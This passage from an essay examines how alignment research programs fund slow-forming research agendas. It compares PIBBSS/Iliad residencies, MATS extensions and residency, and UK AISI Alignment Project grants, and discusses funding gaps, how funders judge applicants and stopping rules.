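PIBBSS and Iliad ran a short first stage in London from January 5 to February 13, 2026. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, residents would work full-time with a mentor for six weeks, receive $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority, and finish with a research proposal. Iliad would then help them submit it to outside funders, aiming to secure another 6 to 24 months of funding. The money might pay for a new research group or for a project carried out at PIBBSS, at a university or independently.

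The call for applicants listed 35 research directions and left 15 of them fairly open for residents to develop. One of these was "From Atoms to Agents", so our researcher might have fitted in, provided she had research experience equivalent to a doctorate in mathematics, physics or computer science. She could have applied without a result, by describing what is wrong with existing definitions of a goal and how she planned to look for a better one.

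The weak point is that outside funders made the next decision. After six weeks, her mentor would know a lot about how she works, but the funders would mostly see a proposal. If they judged the plan rather than her, she would have had to choose it by mid-February and then defend it.

Iliad soon replaced this pilot with two programs: the Iliad Intensive, a taught course of about a month, and the Iliad Fellowship, which offers three months of mentored research. People who did very well in the Intensive could move on to the Fellowship. The organizers wanted fellows to have enough time to produce substantial research, but they didn't explain the change further. In their later announcements, they didn't report how many residents won follow-on funding, so we can't tell whether six weeks had been enough.

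The first Intensive, in April 2026, accepted 16 of 40 applicants and gave each $5,000 for travel and housing. Iliad mainly looked for mathematical ability. When someone asked whether undergraduate calculus and probability plus some self-taught algebra and analysis would be enough, an organizer replied that it probably would have been in April. So the Intensive was much easier to get into than MATS, and it selected people for their preparation more than for their ideas.

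Participants in Iliad's April course covered 20 topics in four weeks, at one a day. In their review, the organizers wrote that participants generally liked and recommended the course, but that the teaching was uneven and some weren't convinced by the choice of topics. These are early impressions from one class, and they don't show whether anyone went on to form an agenda.

A course can also teach contested ideas as foundations. The Intensive's material on agent foundations begins with a standard argument. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, someone can lead it through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The course concludes that an agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximizing some consistent measure of value. A commenter objected that this version of the argument is wrong and that the controversy over it has mostly been settled. This is close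 to the central question for our researcher, who wants to know what a goal is, and she would have had one day to study it.

The Fellowship comes closer to a real second stage. Fellows in the cohort from September 7 to December 4, 2026, get $6,000 a month for travel and housing, according to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026). According to a listing on the Effective Altruism website, the Fellowship, like the Residency, ends with a research proposal and help winning 6 to 24 months of funding. If so, Iliad has doubled the time before the proposal but still leaves the longer funding to other funders.

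Iliad (2026) then added three Fellowship cohorts of 11 to 14 weeks, starting in October, November and December. It wanted to bring people into the field sooner because "Timelines are short". That makes sense if new people can quickly become useful on existing research. For someone who needs two years to find her research question, another cohort helps only if there is funding afterwards. Iliad hopes to incubate new research bets like the alignment research groups Timaeus and Simplex, so it may eventually provide some of that funding.

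### Extensions and residencies at MATS

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in the main program and can then apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months, which MATS funds itself. For the autumn 2026 cohort, it advertised an extension stipend of $7,680 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. The stipend comes to about $92,000 over a year, close to what Wentworth earned as an independent researcher in 2021.

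To get an extension, a fellow needs a strong project and a mentor's endorsement. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, about 80 percent of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts received one. MATS also says that about 75 percent of all fellows continue. If both figures describe the same cohorts, about 94 percent of fellows apply and most of them are accepted, so the stricter selection happens at admission to the program.

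The four-month extension in 2024 gives us a little evidence of what fellows do with the extra time. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants, and about three-quarters of them published something, counting blog posts and code. Many felt they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks. They described the main program as a time to explore and the extension as a time to finish experiments and write papers.

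This is good evidence that ten weeks is too short for many research projects. It is weaker evidence about agendas, because the extension helped people finish work on questions they had mostly chosen already. MATS also encouraged them to pursue publications and legible results. Our researcher might spend the same months discovering that her first question was the wrong one, and would then have less to publish than when she began.

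In August 2026, MATS announced a separate Residency that is much better suited to researchers whose agendas form slowly. It lasts 6 to 24 months and takes up to 30 people a year. MATS justifies the length by arguing that foundational problems in AI safety often need "years of sustained, concentrated effort", and it wants residents to take calculated risks. The Anchor track offers a two-year staff position to people who want to develop an independent agenda. The Incubation track is for people founding a new agenda or organization, and the Bridge track brings in experienced people from other fields.

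The Residency is for experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, published or not. A recent graduate with one good hunch probably wouldn't get in, but she could perhaps do the fellowship and an extension first, then apply with 15 months of work. The first residents start in early 2027, so nobody yet knows whether two years as a resident leads to better agendas.

### Government grants

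The largest recent source of individual project grants has been the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. In its first round, the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The grants totaled about £27 million, or roughly £450,000 per project.

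These grants can be long, but their terms don't give recipients much freedom to progress slowly. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends a length of 6 to 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months if UK AISI pays for the project directly. Recipients are normally paid monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones. If they can't finish, the funders review the case and may end the grant or ask for part of the money back, unless there are valid reasons. Independent researchers can apply, usually through a host organization, but applicants without evidence of relevant work are less likely to succeed.

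Applicants also have to describe their deliverables and timeline at the start. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for clearly defined objectives, methods and expected outcomes, and for "clear, tangible outputs". This suits someone whose agenda is already formed. Our researcher could still apply if she promised something that didn't depend on her theory working, such as a paper on how six definitions of a goal fail. UK AISI accepts research papers as deliverables and has no preference between theory and experiment.

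| Program | Length | Money | Number of people | Main basis for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS and Iliad Residency | 6 weeks | $6,000–$15,000 in total | Not stated | Advanced research experience |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11–14 weeks | $6,000 a month in the September cohort | Not stated | Mathematical strength |
| MATS extension | 6 or 12 months | $7,680 a month, plus computing | About 75% of fellows | Mentor's endorsement and project |
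| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Not stated | Up to 30 a year | Research plan, references and past work |
| Alignment Project | 4–24 months | £50,000–£1 million per project | 60 projects | Five criteria, including feasibility and the team |

### Gaps between stages

A staged program can fail even if every decision in it is right, because the researcher may run out of money while waiting. On the Alignment Project's 2025 timetable, an applicant who met the September 10 deadline would hear in November. She would then have two weeks to sign the agreement and about two more to start. Her first payment would come a month after that, three to four months after the deadline if there were no delays.

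A resident who applied for a grant on the day the six-week Residency ended would have had to make her stipend last about five months. That is about $3,000 a month at the top of the scale and $1,200 at the bottom to live on in London. An academic on leave might manage because she still has a salary, and a university that hosts her grant might also pay her before the money arrives. Someone who quit her job to attend probably has neither source of income.

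She would also have needed an open round to apply to. PIBBSS called the funding available to academics moving into alignment "vast" and named UK AISI among the likely funders. When UK AISI announced its first 60 grants, it promised another round in the summer. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar program in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A resident who had planned her year around the summer round would have had to make new plans.

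Gaps between stages also change who stays. In an invented example, 20 people pass the first stage and 10 percent of those remaining take another job each month. After two weeks, 19 are left, and after four months only 13. If the strongest people get more offers and leave at 20 percent a month, the program loses about 59 percent of them in four months. A funder could easily spend three months finding good people and then lose them while it completes its paperwork.

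MATS has dealt with this better than most. In 2024, fellows generally had to win their own grants for the extension. MATS now arranges this funding, and according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, the extension usually starts about two weeks after the main program. But fellows can still face a gap after the extension ends. Of the 18 people who answered a survey five months after the 2024 extension, 3 had no paid work. Dovetail, a group working on agent foundations, offers a 10-week fellowship with a possible extension "funding permitting", so its fellows can't safely turn down other jobs.

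The obvious remedy is to raise the money for the second stage before the first one starts. Suppose a funder admits 20 people for three months at $6,000 a month each and expects to support 5 of them for another two years at $100,000 a year each. The first stage costs $360,000 and the second costs $1 million. If the funder has only $360,000, it can run a short program, but the second stage will depend on someone else paying for it.

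### What a funder can judge before results

A funder with enough money still has to choose the five people. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* gives a rough model of how the Long-Term Future Fund chose grantees in 2021, which Wentworth got from Habryka, then one of the fund's managers. An applicant usually needed one of three things: an application that showed she understood alignment and had a real strategy, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same understanding. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing, because good applications were rare and newcomers didn't know people the managers trusted.

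None of these is a research result. Wentworth thought that most people who could clearly explain which alignment problems matter most and how they would solve them would get funded. His own applications took about a day, and he usually heard back within a month.

Current programs look at similar evidence but often require more of it at once. For the Anchor track, MATS asks applicants for a research plan, two referees who have supervised or evaluated their work, and their best evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem. Shortlisted applicants then do an interview or a paid work test. The Alignment Project requires applicants to meet all five of its criteria. Under Habryka's model, a stranger with excellent public writing could have won a grant without a referee, but might struggle now.

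A good account of the problem would show a skeptical reader why it matters. Our researcher might describe two networks that behave identically in every test but could behave very differently in a new situation, because one is pursuing a goal and the other has learned a set of habits. If a company can't tell which one it has built, it can't know whether training has removed a bad goal or only the behavior that revealed it. A funder could ask someone from another camp to read the account and explain it back.

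Failed attempts may be even more useful. Suppose she first defined a system's goal as whatever outcome its behavior usually produces. By that definition, a falling rock has the goal of reaching the ground. So she required the system to reach the same outcome from many starting points, but a ball in a bowl also does that. She now suspects that no definition based only on behavior can work. She has no result yet, but a funder can check whether each counterexample works and whether she used it to improve her next attempt.

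The funder should also ask her what she believed a year ago and why she changed her mind. Wentworth makes a similar point about strategy. Arguments someone thinks up after choosing a strategy don't make it any better, so what matters is how they chose it. It is encouraging if she dropped an idea because of the ball in the bowl, and less so if she dropped it when a funder announced a new priority.

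References help most when the referee has seen the applicant's unfinished work, but they favor people who already know established researchers. A work test can partly correct for this. The funder could pay the applicant to spend two days finding out where somebody else's definition of a goal fails.

Nobody has shown that these signs predict who will form a sound agenda, and articulate people will do well on most of them. A funder should therefore record a prediction for each applicant, including those it rejects, and check the predictions after three years.

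### Stopping rules

Patient funding can also pay for years of unproductive work. A researcher who has nothing to show can always say that the problem is hard, and she may sincerely believe it. Without any review, she may also search less systematically, as the lemonade sellers on a fixed wage did.

A review after the first year would limit the loss, but only if the reviewers can recognize a slow agenda that is going well. In the earlier example, 34 people passed a short program and got three years of support, and 7 of them formed sound agendas. Suppose reviewers now stop half of the other 27 after one year. The result depends on how many of the 7 they stop by mistake:

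| Sound agendas stopped by mistake | Sound agendas left | Researcher-years per sound agenda |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 7 | 18 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 16 |
| 24% | 5.3 | 18 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 27 |

If reviewers stop fewer than about a quarter of the sound agendas, the review lowers the cost per surviving agenda. If they can't tell sound agendas from unsound ones and stop half of each, having no review would be much better. A panel that counts papers could easily do that badly.

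According to MATS's *How it works*, participants in its Residency work in blocks and end each one by submitting a summary of their work, their evidence and their next objectives. A panel of staff and advisors judges this by evidence and progress, "not written updates alone". Anchor residents who are making strong progress after 12 months get a further review to guide their second year. These reviews could work well for our researcher if the panel counts a well-argued failure as progress. If it doesn't, she will learn to choose objectives she can meet by the end of each block.

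It would help if she and the reviewers agreed on the stopping conditions before she starts, when neither has anything to defend. She might write that she will give up on behavioral definitions if three serious attempts fail for the same reason, or that she will stop altogether if she can't state a sharper question after 18 months. The reviewers can compare her notes from month 3 with those from month 12. If she could have written the later notes at month 3, that is a bad sign, however many hours she worked. If she has ruled out a whole family of definitions and can explain why, she should probably continue, even without a paper.

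She could revise these conditions if she learned something that made them silly, but she should have to explain the change to someone who doesn't depend on her. The critic who told her a definition failed would be a good choice, but a friend who has already endorsed her twice would not.

A funder can also stop an agenda and keep funding the researcher. If her theory of goals fails for an interesting reason, she may be the best person to try the next one, and another six months would be a reasonable bet. If two agendas fail without producing a sharper question, the funder should probably support someone else. A fixed limit of, say, three years would prevent six-month extensions that each seem reasonable from continuing indefinitely.

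She is more likely to admit failure if she can still pay next month's rent. MATS promises residents four to eight weeks of transition support when they leave, but even eight weeks would cover only about half of the wait for an Alignment Project grant. A funder could instead guarantee three months' pay to anyone who stops early and publishes an account of what failed. The next person who tries to define a goal could then avoid repeating the work on the falling rock and the ball in the bowl.
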